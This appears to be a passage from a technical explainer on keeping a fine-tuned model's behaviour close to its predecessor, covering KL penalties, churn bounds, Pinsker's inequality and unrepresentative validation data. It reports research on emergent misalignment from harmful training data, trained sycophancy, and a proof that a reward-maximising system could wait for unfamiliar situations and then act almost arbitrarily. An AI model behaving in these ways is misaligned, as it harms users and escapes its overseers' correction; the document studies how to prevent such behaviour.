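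Adding more random examples reduced harm further but made more answers incoherent. At the 20% level, 29.6% of answers were incoherent, compared with 14.5% when the original model had answered the same kind of prompts. The contrast was sharper in the 32-billion-parameter model. With 20% of its own answers mixed in, it gave harmful everyday answers 0.9% of the time and incoherent ones 0.4% of the time. With selected examples instead, harmful answers were about as rare (0.8%), but 8.2% of answers were incoherent. As in Thinking Machines Lab's chat experiment, the previous model's own answers worked well as training text. All these figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

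#### Tasks that the penalty blocked

Kaczér and colleagues also tested harmless tasks, including arithmetic with redefined symbols. In one version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so 4 + 2 is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on three such versions from near zero to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0%, 1% and 0%. Models trained with selected safe examples learned all three versions normally. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the model trained with the penalty scored 48%, compared with 37% for ordinary fine-tuning.

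The penalty didn't stop the model from learning a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model never gave an exactly correct answer. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.6%.

### What happens when training continues without the penalty

A KL penalty may suppress a behaviour only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, in which the penalty also suppressed emergent misalignment. A small amount of further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread beyond the trained subject. Developers who rely on recorded outputs to suppress emergent misalignment would therefore need to keep the penalty for as long as they train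 on the harmful or risky material.

A constraint may become less effective as training continues, even if it stays in place. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that stops the model from strengthening a small set of internal features linked to the harmful behaviour. The method reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.

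Removing the penalty early worked better for Yanagisawa and colleagues than in the misalignment studies. In their experiments on hidden preferences for animals, ending the penalty abruptly after the first of three passes over the data gave one of the best combinations of arithmetic learning and protection from the preference. The difference may lie in the data. Their training examples carried a faint trace of a preference, while those in the misalignment studies are themselves harmful, so the model keeps learning harmful behaviour from them after the penalty ends.

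Measurements of emergent misalignment are also unstable. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. After the researchers equalized the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late, when the model had nearly finished learning the main task. In their medical experiments, early stopping prevented the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases. Developers should therefore compare any penalty with early stopping. But early stopping can't replace the penalty in Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, because the model lost old facts while it was learning the new ones.

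### What decides the cost

#### How far the new behaviour is from the old

The formula from the refund example, (label + λ × recorded probability) / (1 + λ), shows why a penalty can leave new facts easy to learn but make reversed rules hard to learn.

Suppose the previous model spreads its probability over many countries when asked where a town is, giving the correct country 0.05 and the highest-ranked wrong country 0.20. With λ = 1, the adapted model gives them about 0.53 and 0.10, and the correct country stays ahead until λ reaches 6.7. Now suppose the new task's answer to 4 + 2 is "8", but the previous model gives "6" a probability of 0.98 and "8" only 0.01. With λ = 1, "8" leads by only 0.505 to 0.49, and it falls behind once λ passes 1.03. The retailer's new returns policy is closer to this second case, because the previous model gives a high probability to refusing requests that staff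 should now approve.

The previous model's score on the new task is a poor guide to this distance. That score was close to zero on both the changed arithmetic and the Faroese questions, but the penalty blocked learning only on the arithmetic. The answers to the Faroese questions are phrases from the passage, so the previous model probably assigned the right words a reasonable probability even when its full answer was wrong. Developers can check this directly by measuring the probability the previous model assigns to the new answers.

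The choice of teacher also affects how much of the new skill is lost. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, trained a small Qwen model on science questions and then on tool use. It then scored 65% on tool use, but its science score had fallen from 60% to 38%. Using the original model as the teacher raised science to 62% and left tool use at 66%. Using the science-trained model raised science to 65%, but tool use fell to 58%. That teacher scored only 20% on tool use, so training the student to match it weakened the newer skill.

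#### The weight of the penalty

Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model on school mathematics. With no penalty, its accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. It reached 88% with a penalty weight of 0.1 and 78% with a weight of 0.3. With a weight of 1, it fell from 66% to 61%.

A weight that works in one study may be far too strong in another. Kaplan and colleagues lost little with a weight of 1, but in the misalignment study 0.1 was enough to stop the model from learning the changed arithmetic. This may be partly because the penalties are calculated differently. Kaplan and colleagues average the divergence over the tokens in an example, while it is unclear from the formula in the misalignment study whether to average or add. If the software adds, a weight of 0.1 on a 100-token answer has the same effect as a weight of 10 on the average. Developers who copy a weight from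 a paper need to check which method it used.

#### The inputs

Both main studies apply the penalty to the training examples. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, half of these were facts the model already knew. For those facts, the correct answer matches the teacher's, so the penalty protects old behaviour without hindering new learning. In the misalignment experiments, every example called for an answer the original model would normally avoid, so the penalty always worked against the new task.

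Developers can avoid much of this conflict by applying the penalty to other inputs, such as a validation set of earlier tasks or separate alignment data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA with replay, which trains on earlier material alongside the new. A KL penalty on the replayed text led to the least forgetting, whether the text was real or written by the model itself. Ordinary training on the same text led to only slightly more. The experiments used a penalty weight of 10 and a small learning rate, both chosen to minimise forgetting.

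### How to read a trade-off curve

A single pair of scores shows what one setting achieved. To see what a method can achieve, developers train with several penalty weights and plot each result as a point, with performance on the new task along one axis and performance on the old task along the other. Kaczér and colleagues' results for different KL weights, averaged over the four harmful sets, give such a curve:

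| KL weight | Harmful, everyday questions | Harmful, trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The second column measures damage to the old behaviour (lower is better), and the third represents new learning (higher is better). Raising the weight from 0 to 0.03 reduces damage by 8 points and learning by about 1 point. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.1 reduces damage by 9 more points but learning by 15. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces learning by another 15 points and damage by less than 2. A developer who can accept only a small loss of learning would look for a setting between 0.03 and 0.1.

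The average doesn't show how much results differ between tasks. For insecure code, a weight of 0.03 cut harmful everyday answers from 4.0% to 0.5%, while learning fell only from 51.6% to 50.2%. For bad legal advice, the same weight left harmful answers at 18.4%, and the next higher weight cut learning by more than half. Developers therefore need to measure this tradeoff at several weights on their own task.

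One method is clearly better than another if it does better on both measures. Selected safe examples, with 1.0% harm and 36.3% learning, beat the KL penalty at 0.1 on both. If each method is better on one measure, the fair comparison is at equal performance on the new task. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, did this for text classifiers by looking for the fewest negative flips within a band around the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model.

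In Schumann and colleagues' experiment on requests to a virtual assistant, the ordinary model had 83.4% accuracy and 3.3% negative flips. Distillation reached 83.5% accuracy with 1.5% flips, and elastic weight consolidation reached 83.3% with 1.6%. Penalizing changes to weights worked about as well as matching outputs, unlike in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that Schumann and colleagues trained on all the old data together with the new, which left less forgetting for the penalty to prevent.

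The paper's own method averages the weights of the old and new models, where α, between 0 and 1, is the old model's share. It reached 83.4% accuracy with 1.4% flips. Each point on a KL curve requires another training run, but developers can try every value of α on the same two finished models. Averaging works only if the new model started as a copy of the old one, because an average of two unrelated models performs badly.

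Less forgetting doesn't always mean a better model. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning over a series of tasks but had lower final average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%. Full fine-tuning learned each task better at first, which made up for its greater forgetting.

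## What does agreement on a validation set guarantee?

The experiments so far show how much performance particular models kept on particular tasks. Some conclusions about agreement hold for any model and any training method, and the simplest follows from counting alone.

### From disagreement to accuracy

Suppose two classifiers give different labels on a share c of inputs. On every other input they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies differ by at most c. If the previous model is right on 90% of inputs and the two models disagree on 1%, the adapted model is right on between 89% and 91%. Negative flips also can't exceed 1%, because each one is a disagreement. Developers can measure c on unlabelled inputs.

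Accuracy falls by the full 1% only if the previous model was right on every input where the two disagree. An update that corrects errors usually does much better. In the opening example of 1,000 items, the models disagreed on at least 100, and accuracy still rose by two points.

Disagreements can also be concentrated in one group. If 2% of the retailer's refund requests come from overseas customers, an overall disagreement rate of 1% could mean that half of those requests get a different answer. If the overall rate is c, the rate in a group that makes up a share s of the inputs can be as high as c/s, so developers who care about a group have to measure its disagreement rate separately.

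### What a clean test shows

Developers can only measure disagreement on a sample, and the rate in later use may be higher. Suppose they test 1,000 independent items and find no regressions. If the true regression rate is r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)^1000. It is 5% when r is about 0.3%, and smaller for any higher rate, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper limit. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 regressions.

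| Regressions found | Upper limit, 1,000 items | Upper limit, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 1.69% | 0.17% |

If no validation items regress, the upper limit on the regression rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of items. To show that fewer than one use in 100,000 regresses, developers would need about 300,000 items without a single regression.

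A failure that affects one request in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing among 1,000 test items, but would occur about 100 times in a million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each test question by estimating the probability that it produces an unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of questions, which made it possible to forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis at up to 1,000 times the tested volume. These forecasts extrapolate a trend, so they are not proven limits.

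The upper limits in the table hold only if the items are independent, come from the same distribution as later use, and have not been used by developers for training or to make any decisions. The count therefore has to come from a test set. Ten questions about each of 100 documents may provide little more information than 100 independent items if the model tends to fail on all the questions about a document together.

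For quantities other than counts, such as an average difference in probability, developers can use Hoeffding's inequality. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, apply it to held-out examples. With confidence 1 − β,

true average ≤ sample average + (b − a) × √(ln(1/β) / 2n)

where n is the number of examples and every value lies between a and b. For values between 0 and 1, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the added margin is 0.039.

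KL divergence has no maximum, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly. One rare input with an enormous divergence could raise the true average by any amount without appearing in the sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cap unbounded measures. If developers count every divergence above 5 as 5, the margin for 1,000 examples is 0.19, far larger than the averages they usually want to certify. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 375,000 examples.

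### The best model under a limit on churn

A limit on churn also restricts how much an update can improve. Jiang and colleagues work out which model has the lowest error among all those whose average divergence from the previous model is at most ε. Let p be the true probabilities of the labels for an input and g the previous model's probabilities. The best permitted model gives

m × p + (1 − m) × g

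with the same m, between 0 and 1, for every input. Jiang and colleagues write this as λp + (1 − λ)g, but λ already stands for the weight of the penalty here. The two are related by m = 1/(1 + λ).

For cross-entropy and KL divergence, the proof has three steps:

1. The problem is convex, so there is a penalty weight λ for which minimising "error + λ × divergence" gives the same model as the limit does.
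2. For one input, the expected error of a model with probabilities h is −(sum of p × ln h). The divergence is −(sum of g × ln h) plus a term that doesn't depend on h.
3. The total to minimise is therefore −(sum of (p + λg) × ln h). It is smallest when h is proportional to p + λg, which gives h = (p + λg)/(1 + λ).

This is the formula from the refund example, with the true probabilities p in place of a single label. Over many similar inputs the labels average out to p, so this model is the target of distillation, which trains on a mixture of labels and recorded probabilities.

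For KL divergence, Jiang and colleagues also prove that

m ≤ √(2ε / average of d²)

where d is the sum of the absolute differences between p and g on an input. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and the previous model gives (0.6, 0.4) on every input, with a limit of 0.01. Then d is 0.6, and m is at most √(0.02/0.36), or about 0.24. The adapted model can move less than a quarter of the way towards the truth. The exact value of m is about 0.225, which gives probabilities of (0.668, 0.332) and corresponds to a penalty weight of about 3.4.

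If the previous model had given (0.88, 0.12), its divergence from the true probabilities would have been only 0.002, and the adapted model could have matched them exactly. The same limit therefore keeps the adapted model further from the true probabilities when the previous model is worse.

The best permitted model moves the same fraction m of the way from the previous model's probabilities to the true ones on every input, so it doesn't correct the worst errors first. If the previous model gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 and the true probability is 0.9, the adapted model gives it 0.2 + 0.7m. With two labels, the adapted model still answers wrongly unless m is above about 0.43.

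#### With a limited number of examples

The mixture formula assumes that developers know the true probabilities and can choose any function as their model. A second theorem in the paper covers training on a sample. Developers train L models with different values of m. They then average the models' outputs, choosing the weights that give the lowest error on the sample while keeping churn on the sample within ε. With high probability, the combined model satisfies

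churn ≤ ε + Δ_C

error ≤ lowest error of any permitted model + constant × (1 + 2B/ε) × (Δ_R + Δ_C + B/L)

Here Δ_C and Δ_R bound how far churn and error on the sample can differ from their true values, for any model in the set under consideration. Both shrink as the sample grows. B is the largest possible loss on one example.

The theorem needs several assumptions that neural networks don't meet:

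- The loss must be convex and bounded, but cross-entropy is unbounded unless developers clip it.
- The set of models must include the previous model and every weighted average of its members. Averaging the outputs of two networks generally gives a function that no single network of the same design computes.
- For each value of m, training must find the best model in the set.

The churn guarantee is useful if Δ_C is small, but the error guarantee is very weak when the churn limit is tight. With a maximum loss B of 5 and a churn limit ε of 0.01, the factor (1 + 2B/ε) is 1,001. Even ignoring the constant, developers would have to train about 50,000 models to bring B/L times this factor down to 0.1.

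Jiang and colleagues kept a single model instead of an average in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't cover those experiments. They trained each previous model on 1,000 examples, then trained a new model on those and 1,000 more, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The table gives the share of test inputs on which the two models disagreed. Each method had to be at least as accurate as training from scratch.

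| Dataset | Training from scratch | Starting from the previous model's parameters | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 10.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Electricity | 18.2% | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Letters | 23.0% | 23.2% | 16.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 32.1% | 26.9% | 22.6% |

Distillation reduced churn on all four of these datasets, while starting from the old parameters made little difference on two of them. Distillation had the lowest churn in 79% of 200 combinations of face-recognition task and network size. This rose to 96% when the previous model had been trained on only 100 examples, although distillation did worse on handwritten characters in that case. These figures slightly overstate how well the methods work because the researchers chose each method's best setting from its test results. Much disagreement also remained, so the experiments support using distillation to reduce churn but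 not to eliminate it.

### Enforcing the limit on separate data

A model can stay within a churn limit on its training data but exceed it on new inputs. This risk usually grows with model size.

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) reduce this risk in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* by dividing the work between two "players", which are parts of the training program. The first uses only the training set to adjust the model's parameters, minimising a weighted sum of the error and the penalties for breaking the limits. The second uses only the validation set to adjust the weights in that sum, giving a limit more weight if the model breaks it. The validation set therefore influences the model only through these few weights, one for each limit and one for the error.

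Suppose developers train 100 models, each with a different penalty weight, without looking at the validation set. For a single model and 1,000 validation examples, Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of 3.9 percentage points. To cover all 100 models at once, developers divide β by 100, which raises the margin to 6.2 points. For 10,000 models, it would be 7.8 points. The size of the models doesn't affect the margin, because the number of parameters doesn't enter the calculation.

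Cotter and colleagues' first theorem uses the same argument with a grid of possible weights. For one limit, losses between 0 and 1, and an optimisation tolerance of 0.01, their formula gives a margin of about 7 points with 1,000 validation examples and 0.7 points with 100,000.

The basic retention method trains the adapted model directly on the recorded outputs for the validation set, so this argument doesn't apply. Developers can get this protection by recording the previous model's outputs on the training inputs, applying the KL penalty there, and using the validation set only to choose λ. Reusing the same validation set for many updates would weaken the protection again.

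#### What the proofs assume

The first theorem holds without convexity, but it requires a procedure that finds a nearly optimal model for any given weights. No such procedure is known for neural networks in general. The second theorem uses ordinary gradient descent instead of this procedure, but it requires the losses to be strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards in every direction around a single lowest point. Neural network losses don't have this shape.

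Both theorems also assume that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. To show that the limits are nearly met, they require that some model meets them by a margin. The previous model does this for a churn limit, since its churn relative to itself is zero.

The guarantees apply to a mixture of the models that training produced, where the software picks one at random for each input. This makes behaviour harder to preserve because a customer could submit the same request twice and get different answers.

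#### What the experiments showed

Cotter and colleagues tested simpler versions of the method, which have no guarantees, on limits for fairness and recall (the share of true cases a classifier finds), but not on limits for churn. The comparison method used all the data both to train the model and to enforce the limits, while theirs used half for each. The table shows the largest amount by which the model exceeded any limit on the test set. A negative number means the model met every limit.

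| Prediction task | Excess, one dataset | Excess, two datasets | Error, one dataset | Error, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-crime communities | 2.2 points | −0.8 points | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Matching business listings | 7.3 points | 7.2 points | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Income above $50,000 | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Reoffending | 3.8 points | 0.4 points | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Using separate data made the model stay within its limits better on three of the four tasks, but raised error by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Part of this increase probably came from training the model's parameters on only half the examples. On simulated data, the benefit was largest for the biggest network and smallest for a linear model, as the theory predicts.

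### Certifying a region of models in advance

The limits described so far apply to finished models, so developers must retest after every update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead look for a range for each parameter such that every model within those ranges meets a requirement, for example at least 90% accuracy on the old task. During later training, the software moves any parameter that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value. The guarantee then holds whatever the new training data contain, even if someone chose them to cause harm.

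To check a region, the method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If one parameter lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and multiplies a value between 1.8 and 2.2, the result lies between 1.62 and 2.42. This gives a range for each output, and the region is safe if even the worst outputs meet the requirement. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

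The ranges widen at each layer, so the calculation becomes more pessimistic in deep or wide networks. In a deep enough network, the early layers may have almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for small image classifiers and for classifiers of hate speech and product reviews. When a small network learned handwritten digits two at a time, the method performed about as well as older methods, including Learning without Forgetting, on the hardest version of the task.

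The guarantee from agreement on a validation set covers average accuracy on the old task, so individual answers can still change. It doesn't ensure that the model learns anything, because a model that never changes would satisfy it.

### From KL divergence to probabilities

A KL divergence of 0.01 is hard to interpret. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on probabilities:

largest difference in probability ≤ √(KL/2)

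The left side, called the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of outcomes. In the mail filter example, the probability of "spam" fell from 0.80 to 0.60, with a KL divergence of about 0.09. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to at most 0.21, close to the actual 0.20.

For generated text, the set of outcomes could be all the answers a reader would accept. To apply the inequality, developers need the divergence for the whole answer, which is the sum of the average divergences at each token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this rule. For forward KL, developers can estimate these averages from the previous model's stored answers.

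| Divergence per token | Tokens | Divergence for the whole answer | Limit on the change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.00001 | 500 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

A divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.5 over 500 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can then differ between the two models by at most √(0.5/2) = 0.5. If the previous model writes an acceptable answer 95% of the time, the adapted model is guaranteed to do so only at least 45% of the time. For 2,000 tokens the limit is 1, which gives no information because no two probabilities can differ by more than that. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which uses √(1 − e^−KL) instead, still gives a limit of 0.93 at that length.

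These are upper limits, and the real change is often much smaller. For example, two models that differ only in how often they write "big" or "large" have a positive divergence but produce equally good answers. But to guarantee a change of at most 0.05 over 500 tokens, developers would need a divergence of about 0.00001 per token.

### How an average hides a reversal

Suppose one refund request in 1,000 mentions an injury caused by the product. For these requests, the previous model gives "refer to staff" a probability of 0.99 and "refuse" a probability of 0.01. The adapted model swaps the two probabilities and leaves its outputs for every other request unchanged. The divergence on the injury requests is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99), or about 4.5, but the average over all requests is only about 0.0045.

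The average divergence would be about the same if every request had moved from probabilities of (0.80, 0.20) to (0.76, 0.24), which would change no labels. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing no injury requests, in which case the measured divergence would be zero.

Li and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no formula can bound the largest divergence from the average alone. In their example, one context occurs with probability p and has a divergence of 1, while every other context has zero divergence. As p shrinks, the average approaches zero, but the largest divergence stays at 1.

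Li and colleagues' guarantee that a step of reinforcement learning improves a model depends on the largest divergence. With a largest divergence of 0.0001 per token and answers of 4,096 tokens, the classical formula allows an error of up to 1,677 in predicting the change in a reward that can't exceed 1. Their best formula reduces this to 8.2, or 4.1 with additional measurements, but both are still too large to be useful in that example. Their training method discards any sampled answer in which a token's divergence exceeds a chosen limit. This controls the largest divergence among the sampled texts, but it can't detect a reversal in a context that no sample contains.

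The average divergence limits how many inputs can change badly. With an average of 0.0045, at most 0.45% of inputs can have a divergence of 1 or more. Developers can use the same reasoning to bound how many confident answers changed. If the previous model gave its chosen label a probability of at least 0.90, that probability must fall to 0.50 or below before another label can replace it, which requires a divergence of at least 0.37. An average of 0.0045 therefore allows at most 1.2% of all inputs to be confident answers that changed. The average doesn't show which answers these are or how much harm they do.

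#### A few tokens can decide the result

Real updates can also concentrate their changes in a few places. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The researchers gave both versions the trained model's responses to competition mathematics problems and compared their probabilities for each next token. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions under one training method and more than 98% under another.

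The team then had one version write the answers, but replaced a small share of its tokens with the other version's choices. Inserting a few of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers gradually brought performance up to the trained model's level. A similarly small number of the original's tokens lowered the trained model's performance to the original's level. Under the first training method, some of the largest changes occurred where the original model had been confident, so checking only the tokens it was uncertain about would have missed them.

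In the experiment, training added a skill by changing only a few tokens, and an update could presumably remove a skill the same way. The average divergence per token would then be small, because most tokens in a solution are numbers and symbols on which the versions agree. Developers can get a better warning by checking the largest divergences in each answer and scoring whole answers. In the same comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions changed many more positions, so an average is more likely to reveal its effects.

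### What agreement does not establish

Agreement with the previous model is no evidence that an answer is correct, since both models may be making the same mistake.

An adapted model can also have a small divergence from the previous model but a large one from the behaviour that the previous model learned to imitate, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. In a case like theirs, staff never reveal a customer's address, but the previous model, trained to imitate them, reveals it 0.5% of the time. The adapted model copies the previous model exactly. The divergence between the two models is then zero, and the forward divergence from the staff's behaviour to the previous model's is only 0.005. But the divergence from the adapted model's behaviour to the staff's is infinite, because the adapted model sometimes reveals an address and staff never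 do.

A limit on divergence also does not rule out a complete change of behaviour in an unusual situation. If the previous model behaves in a certain way 1% of the time, an adapted model that always behaves that way can have a reverse KL divergence of only ln(100), or about 4.6, for the whole answer, however long it is. Over 500 tokens, this is about 0.009 per token. If the situation arises in only one conversation in 1,000, it adds about 0.000009 to the average per-token divergence across all conversations.

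Cohen and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate people will give some probability to many behaviours in situations it has never encountered, because its training data doesn't rule them out. They prove that an idealised imitator does little to constrain a system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a reward. The system can wait for an unfamiliar event and then do almost anything that increases its reward. Training the imitator on more data hardly helps. They found a mild version of the effect when they fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning. The danger is probably smaller in ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples, because there is no reward to exploit.

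Two models can also give the same outputs for different reasons. Suppose one mail filter recognises a bank's real messages by their content and another by the sender's address. As long as every real message comes from that address and no fraudulent one does, the filters can agree on the entire test set, with a KL divergence of zero. If the bank changed its address, the first filter would still accept its messages, but the second would mark them as spam. The limits above would no longer apply, because they all assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

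## What happens when the validation set does not represent later use?

Developers choose the validation set before release, so it may not match the inputs users later send. If it doesn't, the training penalty preserves performance on the wrong inputs, and the measured disagreement between the previous and adapted models can be far too low. The limit on how much performance can worsen applies only to kinds of input that the validation set contains.

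### How far disagreement can grow

For each kind of input, let p be its share of the validation set, q its share of later use, and d the rate at which the two models disagree on it. Then

disagreement on the validation set = sum of p × d

disagreement in later use = sum of q × d

If no kind of input is more than M times as common in later use as in the validation set, each q is at most M × p, so the second sum is at most M times the first. The same limit applies to the average KL divergence because KL divergence is never negative.

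Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the validation set, and the update changes half of the answers to them and no other answers. The old and new models then disagree on 0.5% of the validation set. If medical questions later make up 20% of use, the models will disagree on 10% of questions. Disagreement grows by a factor of 20, as the share of medical questions does, because it occurs only on those questions. If the update had instead changed 0.5% of the answers to every kind of question, disagreement would stay at 0.5% whatever users asked.

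If the validation set has no medical questions, the adapted model could change every medical answer without affecting the measurement, however large M is. "Medical" may also be too broad a category. If the set's medical questions are all about exercise and later users ask about drug doses, the set has no examples of the questions they ask.

A few validation examples of one type of question are only slightly better than none for estimating how often answers to that type change. A validation set of 1,000 questions with 1% on medicine has 10 medical questions. If 5 of the 10 answers change, the 95% interval for the true rate of changed medical answers runs from 19% to 81%. If 20% of questions in later use are medical, they could then add 4 to 16 percentage points to overall disagreement. Even if none of the 10 answers change, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, which would add 5 points.

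The share of each question type also affects training. If an update causes a divergence of 2 on every medical question, it adds 0.02 to the average when medical questions are 1% of the set, and 0.40 when they are 20%. With λ = 1, an improvement of 0.05 in the new-task error would outweigh the first penalty but not the second. Developers who expect medical questions to rise from 1% to 20% in later use can count each medical question 20 times and every other question about 0.8 times. With only 10 medical questions, however, the model may fit only those 10.

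Raising the penalty weight λ does not make up for unrepresentative inputs. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) derives an upper bound on how much safety a model loses when developers use substitute data to preserve safety. One term in the bound depends on the penalty weight. Separate terms depend on how far the substitute inputs and outputs are from the original ones, and a heavier penalty does not remove these terms.

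*GR-SAP* (2026) splits the mismatch in a similar way, for developers who no longer have a model's original safety data and use the model to generate a replacement. The KL divergence between the original and replacement data equals the divergence between their questions plus the average divergence between their answers. When the goal is to preserve the previous model's behaviour, its recorded outputs are correct by definition, so the whole mismatch comes from the inputs. The paper treats the difference between the questions as small because their meanings are similar. But the questions can be similar on average even if the replacement lacks one kind of question, in which case the divergence is infinite.

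### Protecting broad behaviour with a few hundred examples

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) trained models on data that teaches a useful or narrow skill but also tends to spread an unwanted behaviour. They tested how well they could prevent the spread using a set of good examples that was less than a quarter the size of the training data and did not cover all the situations where the unwanted behaviour appears.

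They compared seven methods. Two were mixing the good examples into the training data, sometimes with extra weight, and applying a KL penalty to them, with the initial model as the teacher. The other five work as follows:

- **A representation constraint** keeps the model's internal values on the good examples close to those of the initial model.
- **Gradient projection** removes the part of each training step that would affect the loss on the good examples.
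- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.
- **Safe LoRA** restricts the adapter to directions in which safety training changed the model's weights.
- **O-LoRA** trains separate adapters for the good examples and the new task, and keeps their changes from overlapping.

#### Harmful medical advice

In one experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment on other subjects. They wanted the model to give bad advice on medicine but behave well everywhere else, as a stand-in for any behaviour that is acceptable in one context and dangerous in others. Their examples of good behaviour were about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers to general questions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted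 scores below 80 as misaligned because the original model never scored below 80.

Mixing in the good examples made the model's general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight helped protect that behaviour, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of general behaviour and medical learning. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods in the plot, and O-LoRA did so poorly that the researchers left it out. Training longer with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further but did not remove it.

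#### Sycophantic mathematics

The other experiment concerned sycophancy, defined here as confirming a user's false claim even though the model can produce the right answer. Azarbal and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some of the examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. These answers were always correct, so the model always agreed.

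The training improved the model's mathematics, including on remainder problems it had not practised. It also taught the model to agree with wrong answers about divisors and other mathematics and, to a lesser degree, about capital cities and medicine. All the good examples showed the model correcting a user who had named the wrong capital city.

The KL penalty and the representation constraint again did well, but gradient projection did best. The ranking is uncertain because results varied widely across each method's six training runs.

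#### Why the KL penalty beat mixing

The good answers in the medical experiment did not come from Qwen, the model being trained. Mixing them in therefore taught Qwen the wording and habits of another source, while the KL penalty used only the initial model's probabilities on the same text. One of the researchers gave this as the likely reason for the gap in a reply to a reader. They added that the examples came from a collection of paired answers, and that some of the preferred answers were good only compared with the alternative.

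The experiment therefore changed both the kind of loss and the source of the answers. If the initial model had written the answers, training on them would, on average, have pushed the model in the same direction as a forward KL penalty, and the gap would probably have shrunk. The researchers said this would be worth testing.

Kaczér and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with mixing in selected safe examples beating a KL penalty. This is probably partly because they applied their penalty to the harmful training examples, while Azarbal and colleagues applied theirs to separate ones. The number of good examples does not explain the difference, since 5% of the training data in the study by Kaczér and colleagues is only about 270 examples. Variety may matter more, because a more diverse safety dataset worked better than the original examples when Azarbal and colleagues mixed it in.

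None of the seven methods achieved both full learning and full protection. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a later method that uses an additional adapter to strengthen the unwanted trait temporarily during training, so that the model is under less training pressure to learn it. This method achieved a better trade-off between learning and protection than the regularisation methods in that comparison.

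### Which examples protect which behaviour

In the mathematics experiment, good examples prevented sycophancy on common divisors only when they corrected wrong claims about common divisors, not claims about more distant subjects. This suggests that examples protect behaviour close to them, but a smaller experiment by the same researchers shows that this rule is incomplete.

Researchers taught a Gemma model to name a colour when given a position and a trigger word. The words came from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings such as "kf4w6ec". After training on 12 words per category, the model was right every time, even for new words. They then reversed the colours for positive emotions only and fine-tuned the model on 9 words from that category. The model learned the change but also applied it to every other category, where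 its accuracy fell to zero.

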